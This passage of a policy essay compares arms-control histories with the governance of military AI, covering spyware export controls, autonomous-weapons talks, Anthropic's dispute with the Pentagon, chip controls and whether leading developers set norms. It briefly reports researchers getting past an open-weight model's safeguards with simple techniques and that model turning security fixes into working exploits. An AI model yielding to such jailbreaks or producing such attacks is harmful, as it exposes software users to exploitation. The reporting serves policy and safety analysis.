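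Russia and Iran now cite the convention as proof that existing law is not enough for cyberspace. The argument is weak because the convention is about how police cooperate against criminals and does not limit what armies and intelligence services may do to other states.

### Who may buy hacking tools

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and activists found that European companies had sold surveillance equipment to governments in Libya, Egypt and Bahrain. Britain and France took the problem to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of arms-supplying states formed in 1996 whose export control list also covers submarines. In December 2013 its members agreed to require export licences for tools for breaking into computers, as Britain had proposed, and for systems for monitoring internet traffic, as France had proposed.

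The United States agreed to this text but then had trouble applying it. When the Commerce Department published draft rules in May 2015, security companies and researchers sent in hundreds of objections. The rules covered the technology for developing "intrusion software", and a researcher who finds a flaw in a product often has to write such software to show that the flaw is real. Sending it to the product's maker in another country could have required an export licence. The control was meant to protect activists from spyware, but it might have delayed the repair of such flaws.

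Washington withdrew its draft and asked the other members to reopen the text, but it did not try to remove the controls altogether. In 2017 the members agreed to exempt reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and the American rules took effect in March 2022. The United States acted more on behalf of a large industry that nobody had consulted properly than to guard its own weapons.

The controls did not stop the trade. Israel, home to some of the best-known spyware companies, uses the Wassenaar lists but is not a member of the arrangement. Its government approved exports of Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists and opponents. Pegasus can take over a phone without the owner touching anything. In 2021 the United States restricted American sales to its maker, NSO Group.

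Under one of the 2015 norms, states were already supposed to "seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious ICT tools", as quoted in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021). Britain and France tried to make this more specific in February 2024 by starting the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks among governments, companies and campaigners about commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than twenty governments supported a code of practice, promising among other things to control exports, supervise their own agencies' use of such tools and avoid buying from irresponsible sellers. The organisers then turned to standards for the companies.

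The code is voluntary, and Israel was not among its first supporters. The United States backed the Pall Mall Process at its launch and said in 2025 that it would support the code, but that August its immigration agency revived a contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel. By July 2026 commercial intrusion tools were among the threats governments raised most often at the United Nations, according to UNIDIR, but governments were not close to agreeing on a binding limit on their sale.

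### What the leader got

The United States got its preferred norm against attacking infrastructure into a text that every UN member has endorsed, but attacks that the norm prevented are harder to find. Governments accused of attacking power grids deny it, as do those accused of using gas, but denying a cyberattack is weaker evidence of a norm. Exposure ruins the tools, so a government would hide a cyber operation even if nobody thought it wrong. The promise on commercial espionage, which was backed by sanctions, had more visible effects.

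No arms-control agreement covers cyber weapons. The United States has helped to prevent one, with support from many other governments, using the excuse that nobody knows how to verify a ban. It could not stop Russia from raising the subject or from winning a separate treaty on cybercrime, because both needed only a majority vote. Its opposition has had the most effect where the rules require consensus.

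Britain and France started both attempts at an export regime, although neither was the strongest cyber power. The United States got the Wassenaar text changed after its own companies complained, but neither it nor the Europeans could set the terms for Israeli sellers and their customers.

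## Who has written the rules for military AI so far

In October 2026, 163 governments voted in a United Nations committee to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against. Three weeks later, at a conference where any state can block a decision, governments agreed to draft a text but did not agree on whether it would be binding. No treaty yet deals specifically with military AI. Existing rules come from the Pentagon, voluntary declarations, AI companies, and export officials in Washington and Beijing.

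The United States probably has the strongest military AI, because American companies make many of the best models and design most of the most powerful chips. The first developer is harder to name, since "military AI" covers everything from decades-old missile defences on ships to programs that suggest bombing targets. Russia and Ukraine were probably the first to make large-scale use of cheap drones that can steer themselves through the last part of an attack.

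### The Pentagon's directive

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, generally regarded as the first national policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, so the directive doesn't require a human to approve each attack, although people often think it does.

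The main restraint is a review in which senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including those that defend ships and bases against fast attacks while an operator supervises, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A January 2023 revision kept this structure and added requirements drawn from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

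The directive binds the American armed forces, which gives it more weight than any international text on the subject so far. But the Pentagon doesn't publish its reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether the directive has stopped or changed a weapon. The Pentagon can also rewrite it without asking Congress or any ally.

### The Political Declaration

The State Department tried to spread similar standards abroad. In February 2023 it published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and that November it issued a revised version with ten measures. Countries that endorse it promise to review AI weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is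 not legally binding and does not prohibit any weapons.

The United States proposed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It got most of what it wanted in the text, partly because much of the text described what the Pentagon already required of itself. By late 2024 nearly sixty governments supported the declaration, many of them American allies, but China, Russia and India did not. It is unknown whether rivals would keep to the declaration, because the main ones never joined.

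The February version had also asked governments to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out. The United States later got the same promise from China, its main rival, when Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to want anything else, so both gave up little by agreeing. It is still the only limit on military AI that the two have stated together, and they reached it in a meeting between leaders, outside the coalition that the United States had gathered.

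The declaration's supporters held their first full meeting in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups. The second Trump administration has not publicly renounced the declaration, but seems to have done little to promote it. In 2025, Stokes responded to this kind of neglect by calling for Washington to "rejoin" the race to set the rules. It is hard to name an army that has changed a weapon or a procedure because of the declaration.

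### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. About sixty governments supported a short "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both supported it, but they have not both supported a REAIM document since.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint for action". About sixty governments supported it, including the United States, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present supported the final document, but the United States and China did not.

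The change of government in Washington and the tension between the United States and Europe probably explain more of the fall in support than the texts becoming more specific. Greater specificity usually loses some support, but the 2024 blueprint was already fairly specific and kept its support. The Netherlands and South Korea did persuade the General Assembly to take up military AI as a separate subject in 2024. Like the declaration, the summit documents are voluntary, and there is no public sign that they have changed what armies do.

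### China's narrow ban

In 2018 China told the United Nations that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper it defined an "unacceptable" weapon as one that is lethal, operates with no human intervention from start to finish, cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that take it beyond what its makers expected.

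Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop, and probably no army has a weapon that fits the whole description. A ban on these terms would let China build nearly any weapon it is likely to want. China has also called on governments to keep weapons under human control, and it abstained in the October 2026 vote. It has therefore sounded more favourable to a treaty than the United States without committing to one that would limit its own forces.

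### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the agreement that includes the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members customarily decide everything by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draw up the "elements" of a possible instrument. Two years later, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

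*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports a senior diplomat's account that the American position hardened during 2026. Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey supported that position. The United States formally approached at least six countries about the draft through diplomatic channels, and two diplomats said that both the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. One diplomat took the approaches as a sign that Washington was at least trying to reach consensus.

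The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, their chairman later told a United Nations meeting. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, describes the provisions that remained. States should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the targets, duration and area of an attack, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much, and responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine.

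The ICRC objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support but was dropped from the final report.

The same dispute has gone differently in the General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour and Russia against. By 2025 the United States was voting against too. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that the committee vote of 29 October 2026 was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, and that Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States were opposed. The resolution called on the convention's members to "advance to negotiations",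 but it could not make them do so.

Before the members met in Geneva on 16 November for their five-yearly review conference, governments made three rival proposals for what the experts should do next. The last row of the table shows what the conference decided.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
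| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador, as a committee chair | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An "instrument" of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

In its paper of 4 November, the United States argued that governments could update a non-binding text faster as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratified it. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the United States also said no one had shown that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. The United States cited "State practice" as proof that autonomy, used properly, can make attacks safer for civilians. This is close to what Bode and Huelss predicted, since armed forces have used such systems for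 years and a government now presents that use as a reason not to restrict them.

Support for a treaty was broad, though the count varies by source and definition. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that 130 countries favour a binding instrument, of which more than 70 were ready to negotiate. The coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a count of 98 halfway through the conference. Jurist, a legal news service, describes these 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. By any of these figures, treaty supporters made up a majority of the convention's members or close to it.

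Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the final night. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the account is consistent with the final document. Russia had already delayed the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. On Friday afternoon the draft still provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Treaty supporters then made a series of concessions, until at about two in the morning the text proposed only to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

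The experts will meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028, and must recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. They too must agree by consensus. Switzerland, which presided, called the decision a "significant step forward". It goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts will draft an instrument instead of its elements. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". In August it had joined the United Nations secretary-general in saying that the conference offered the clearest path to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

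This is unusually good evidence that states can block a rule. A clear majority backed the proposal, but it failed because adoption required consensus. It is weaker evidence about leadership in AI, because Russia and the United States owed their influence more to the consensus rule than to their AI. Russia is behind the United States in most kinds of AI, yet by Løvold's account Russia held out longest, and its objection alone would have been enough to block the proposal. The American proposal also failed in part, since Washington wanted five years and a guarantee that the result would not be binding.

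States that want a treaty could leave the convention and write one elsewhere, as they did with landmines, but some hesitate. Japan, for example, told the United Nations in 2024 that effective rules need the participation of every state with advanced technology. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan but not its neighbours. Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than blinding lasers were in 1995, because autonomy is already in use in missile defences and drones, and a software update can add it to a weapon that inspectors have already seen.

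### Anthropic's two limits

Companies have more say over military AI than they had over gas or submarines, because they set terms of use for their general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to the American AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms for its Claude models ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

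In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Pentagon officials said that they had no plans to use Claude in either of the ways Anthropic had ruled out, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Anthropic refused to drop the limits, saying that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance.

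On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk". That designation had been meant for firms that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on American systems. It keeps military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the same day. It said it shared both of Anthropic's concerns, but it accepted use for "all lawful purposes". The published wording bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That policy is chiefly Directive 3000.09, which does not require a human to approve each attack and which the Pentagon can change. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added firmer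 wording against surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended Trump's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it while it considered the case. The two rulings left Anthropic free to work for civilian agencies but shut out of new Pentagon contracts, pending further rulings.

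The dispute resembles the sale of armed drones, except that this time the United States is the buyer rejecting a supplier's conditions. Anthropic could refuse to sell on other terms, but it could not stop the Pentagon from going to a competitor. Its refusal drew attention to the surveillance question and may have helped produce the extra wording in OpenAI's contract. The refusal also changed the Pentagon's supplier, but it is less clear that it changed what the Pentagon may do with autonomous weapons.

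### Chips and models

The American controls on chips are the strictest rules any government has made about AI and other countries' armed forces. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them, and it would normally refuse those licences. One stated reason was that China's armed forces used such computing power to develop weapons.

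The first version of the chip rule applied only to chips that were both very powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the leading designer, soon offered China a version of its best chip that exchanged data at 400. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection-speed test and measured processing power instead, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit the new rule. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the essential manufacturing equipment, tightened their own export rules in 2023 after American pressure. Otherwise, China could have bought some of the machines from them instead of from American companies.

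The controls have clearly changed conduct, since lawful sales of the best chips to China largely stopped and Nvidia redesigned its products more than once. But CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies still trained strong models. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than any the rules had allowed, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Washington loosened the controls when it began to worry more about lost sales, as it had with the drone rules.

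China learned from American chip rules, which extend to foreign-made goods. In October 2025 it announced a similar rule, under which foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even tiny amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, metals that chipmakers and arms makers need. Beijing suspended the measure for a year after Trump and Xi met that autumn.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that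 preventing misuse was one of its aims. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The American controls are easier to enforce than the Chinese ones are likely to be. Only a few factories in the world can make the best chips, and customs officers can seize chips at the border. AI models are files, and Chinese companies have already given many of theirs away. The two biggest suppliers aim their controls largely at each other and have agreed on nothing, so neither country's controls amount to an export regime in the usual sense. The controls affect who can build military AI, but they contain no standard for how an army that has it should behave.

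### Which rules have changed conduct

Control over supply has had the most visible effects so far. The documents on how armies should use AI are either voluntary or, in the case of the Pentagon's directive, applied in secret.

| Rule | Written by | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon | Binding on American forces, but its effect is not publicly known |
| Political Declaration | United States | On paper only, as far as outsiders can tell |
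| REAIM documents | Coalitions led by the host governments | On paper only |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | United States and China | A joint statement that neither is known to have been tempted to break |
| Experts' report of September 2026 | Members of the conventional weapons convention, by consensus | On paper only |
| Anthropic's two limits | A company | Changed the Pentagon's choice of supplier, and perhaps a competitor's contract |
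| Chip controls | United States, with Japan and the Netherlands | Changed sales and chip designs, with smuggling and later exceptions |
| Controls on 23 technologies | China | Advance registration in force, the rest still a draft |

Sales are also much easier to observe than restraint. If the Pentagon's reviewers had turned down a weapon, or an ally had dropped one after signing the declaration, there might be no public record of it. The usage rules may have had somewhat more effect than the table shows, but no government has yet cited an example.

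## Does the history support the claim that responsible actors must lead in AI?

Some governments and AI companies argue that a responsible actor must lead in AI because the leader will influence how everyone else behaves. The five histories give little support to the idea that rivals copy a leader's restraint, but more to the weaker claim that some limits can't work unless the leader accepts them. People who want a lead also have reasons unrelated to rules, which may be good even if this one isn't.

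### The claim in its holders' words

Four former US defence secretaries applied the claim to states in 2020. In *America Must Shape the World’s AI Norms — or Dictators Will*, published in Defense One, they warned that if the United States did not lead the development of AI and build its own values into it, "authoritarian regimes will ensure it reflects theirs". They reasoned that developers embed their values in products whether they mean to or not. They wanted the United States to lead in research, supply the world with systems that reflect democratic values, and lead talks on standards, especially for war.

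In *AI Is Already at War* (2023), Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, bases her argument more on military power. She argues that American military superiority underwrites the "rules-based international order" and that China may not accept the same ethical limits, particularly on fully autonomous weapons. Stokes, Scharre and Wallin treat rule-making as work that must be done in addition to gaining a technical lead. In *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, published in Breaking Defense, they ask the United States to develop compatible systems with its allies, share testing methods, and work with China on common dangers while still trying to stay ahead of it.

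Anthropic makes a version of this claim about companies. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI models to behave, describes the company's work as a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the intended effect on other companies a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says competitors can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they copy practices that help it recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. Amodei thinks this "works better if you are the leading company", but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

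Amodei has also made this argument about states, proposing in a 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI, delay its rivals' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. In a January 2026 essay, summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he asked democracies to outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

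By September Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The November essay added an outline for American legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and the overall pace of development.

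The strong form of the claim depends on five assumptions:

- The responsible actor will stay ahead.
- It will restrain itself while it is ahead.
- Others will copy its restraint, and not only its technology.
- Being ahead gives it influence that a close follower lacks.
- A worse actor's lead would produce worse rules.

Each of these assumptions is plausible, but the claim depends on all five. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about a third. They aren't really independent, so this is only an illustration of how several likely assumptions can be unlikely to all hold.

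### How long AI leads last

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and only three countries had armed drones for about a decade after the first US drone strike. Leads in AI models are much shorter, at least among released models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best closed models, which companies sell access to but don't let others download, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It measures how far behind an open-weight model is by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its developer released the weights in November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight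 model comes out.

Open-weight models trail closed models by more in hacking than in general ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *Open-weight models*, from Barry's research group, Epoch AI, puts the general gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. These figures don't show that the gap is growing, because the cyber estimate measures a narrower skill than the other two.

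American companies are even closer to one another. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch's general index, with a new Google model close behind (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November a newer Claude model had set the record.

The leaders may be further ahead than these comparisons suggest. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The United States has also received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with about 10% for China, according to an Epoch count in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

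A short lead can also last for years if the leader keeps renewing it. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The responsible actor may well stay ahead for years, but others will probably be able to offer any dangerous ability it withholds within months of its decision.

None of these measures shows which army is ahead, because a three-month lead in models gives little advantage if the army takes three years to buy them. According to Flournoy's article, the Pentagon takes years to write requirements for what it buys and struggles to adopt AI that American companies already have.

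Canfil expects early limits to appeal only to a leader that suspects its lead will be short. On these figures, American leaders should be unusually interested in limits. Amodei's proposals fit that expectation, but the American position on autonomous weapons, which hardened during 2026, does not. One possible reason is the secrecy that Canfil stresses, since officials who know about unreleased American models but not unreleased Chinese ones may think they have more time than they do. They may also expect to renew the lead every few months, and so not expect it to end by any particular date.

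### Whether the leader restrains itself

President Obama's limits on drone strikes are a poor precedent because his successor loosened them. The Pentagon can rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons just as easily.

Anthropic's record is mixed. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By late 2026 it was releasing models that set records. The 2023 document did not promise to stay behind, and it discussed the risk of speeding up dangerous technology. Still, a company that hopes to influence others by leading has less reason to hold back the product that gives it the lead.

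Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. It did so with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

### Whether anyone follows

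The aftermath of the Mythos decision is the best evidence so far on whether competitors copy this kind of restraint. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similar abilities. They got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch's own test also found the model dangerous. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

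Z.ai matched the capability but did not show the same restraint. Similarly, the other three states that had destroyed satellites with missiles did not join the American pledge on anti-satellite tests. Anthropic's caution did give defenders several months to repair their software. That is a real benefit of having a careful company in the lead, but it is different from setting a norm that competitors follow.

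Practices that demand less of a company seem to spread more easily. Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, called for steps like Anthropic's embedded evaluators across the industry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, also responded favourably to the call for a slower pace. All of this is recent and so far consists largely of promises by American companies that answer to the same government.

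Anthropic doesn't expect its example to be enough for anything that requires sacrifice. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as Amodei's September essay, quotes the company as saying that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

Under the speed limit in the law that Amodei outlined, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already follows a version of this rule but waits 14 days, according to *AI*, a technology newsletter post (Parekh, 2026). A company can't easily wait three months alone when its main competitor is level with it. Even if the law covered every American company, the wait would use up most of a 93-day lead over China's best open-weight model, unless it slowed Chinese developers too.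 Amodei would try to protect the American lead with stricter controls on chips.

### Whether influence depends on being first

In *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, Fang and Zhang (2025) distinguish being ahead in a technology from leading others. They argue that a country leads only if it sets a norm and others accept it, and that buying or imitating its products doesn't count as acceptance. They use the example of Usain Bolt, who was the fastest runner but was not regarded by other runners as their leader for that reason. Sebastian Coe also won Olympic gold medals, but he gained influence over the sport by later running its governing body. Huawei, a Chinese company, made good, cheap telecommunications equipment, yet many countries followed an American ban on it. The histories contain similar cases, such as Australia, which had no chemical weapons but organised the main export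 controls on their ingredients.

China now has some influence over the rules for civilian AI despite being behind in models. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) cite an official Chinese count of 505 proposals to two international standards bodies in 2025, many of them about AI and the internet. Chinese companies have also invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. Wong and Fedasiuk think that a government with Huawei equipment in its data centres and Chinese consultants advising its ministry may adopt Chinese-style regulation because it is convenient. They acknowledge a debate over whether the many proposals show real influence or an effort to raise the numbers, and they say little about how armies use AI.

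Even some people who want American values to prevail doubt that an American lead in AI would spread them. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, points out that American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned it into a tool of surveillance and censorship. Drexel wants Washington to put more effort into diplomacy and into systems that other countries would want to adopt.

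The same doubt applies to companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company can run a race to the top from second place, and that running it from first also draws everyone into a faster race for capability. Amodei agrees that it works to some extent from behind, but less powerfully. The case for being first rather than near the front therefore depends on how much weaker the effect is from behind, which nobody seems to have measured.

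### Whether a worse leader means worse rules

Wong and Fedasiuk have good evidence that Chinese rules for civilian AI would restrict speech. Under one Chinese standard, developers should sample 4,000 items from a source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and their political slant remains even after researchers remove the basic filters. Products built on these models may carry the same censorship.

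It is less clear that a Chinese lead would produce worse rules for war. China has sounded more favourable than the United States to a treaty on autonomous weapons, although the ban it proposes would cover almost no weapons that armies want. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long.

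The older cases don't show that rules turn out badly when a bad actor leads. Germany's use of submarines and gas led other governments to make rules against what Germany had done. But this is not very reassuring, because those governments acted after years of war and many thousands of deaths. A worse actor's lead can do great harm before anyone agrees on a rule. Germany had also lost, and if it had won, it would have had much more say over the rules that followed.

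### Three replies

Supporters of the claim can answer that a leader is useful even if nobody copies it, because it can block bad rules. The United States has helped to hold off talks on a cyber treaty this way. But much of its power to do so came from consensus rules, which give the same power to states that are behind in the technology. Where a majority decides, other states can outvote it. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to take part more actively in standards bodies, and a better AI model would not make up for its absence there.

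The more convincing reply is that a leader's participation may be necessary even if its lead is not sufficient. Governments could not eliminate the main stockpiles of chemical weapons without the United States and the Soviet Union. If an agreement on AI has to include the strongest developers, it matters who they are and what they want in return. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. On this view, a lead is valuable because the leader can bargain with it.

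A leader that bargains this way has to be willing to give something up. In his September essay, Amodei asked for eventual coordination with China and, meanwhile, a ban on selling it powerful chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. The Soviet Union objected similarly in 1946, when the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs only after others had accepted controls. The November essay does mention one small success, a White House effort to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline requires each government to do something useful without freezing either one's position.

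The histories are weakest at answering the objection that AI could give a more decisive advantage than any of the five technologies. Amodei says AI progress has sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If that put one country far enough ahead, that country might be able to impose rules without persuading anyone. The closest comparison is the American atomic monopoly, which didn't get Washington the agreement it wanted. But atomic bombs, unlike AI, did not help to design their successors. Drexel thinks a lead large enough to impose rules this way is unlikely, since Chinese developers have stayed only months behind. The American advantage in computing power is still a reason not to rule it out.

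If AI did give one country such an advantage, others might obey its rules without believing in them, so this reply is about coercion. It also requires a lot of trust in the leader. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful, and how China would react if it saw the United States gaining an overwhelming advantage. A rival that expected to lose permanently would have a reason to act before that happened.

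### Reasons to lead that don't depend on norms

Flournoy's main concern is that if China led in military AI, it could move too fast in a war for American forces to keep up. That is an argument about deterrence, and it would hold even if no government ever copied an American rule.

Anthropic's 2023 document gives a different reason, safety research. It argues that some serious dangers may appear only in very capable models, and that some methods for making AI safer work only on large ones. Researchers therefore need access to models near the frontier. They can have that access without their employer being first, and outside evaluators embedded in a company might get some of it too.

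The five histories provide almost no evidence about whether these arguments are right. Someone could accept either argument, reject the claim about norms, and still want the United States or Anthropic to lead. But someone who wants a lead for deterrence needs separate evidence to claim that it would also produce better norms.

### Where companies differ from states

A government can pass a law that binds all the companies under it, but no one can do this to rival states. A careful company doesn't have to persuade its competitors if it can persuade its legislature. Being ahead may help, because the company has expertise and can bring a draft, as a leading state does at arms talks, but it has no vote. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

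Companies also have commercial interests, which make their proposals for regulation suspect. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race that Amodei wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The American proposal of 1925 to ban exports of poison gas met the same suspicion, because it would have suited countries that made their own. In Amodei's favour, the November essay says that American states should be able to pass stricter laws in most areas and obeying a new law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to protect its position would probably ask for the opposite.

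States can coordinate by signing a treaty, but rival companies that agree to slow down may break competition law. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government help. Governments can also overrule the limits a company sets, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic's.

In other ways companies have more influence than the comparison with states suggests. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. Companies in one country also compete for the same employees and customers, who can leave a careless firm for a careful one. States have no close equivalent to this, so the fact that Russia and China did not copy American restraint in space is only weak evidence about what OpenAI or Google will do. It is better evidence about Z.ai, which is outside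 American law and mostly recruits from a different pool of engineers.
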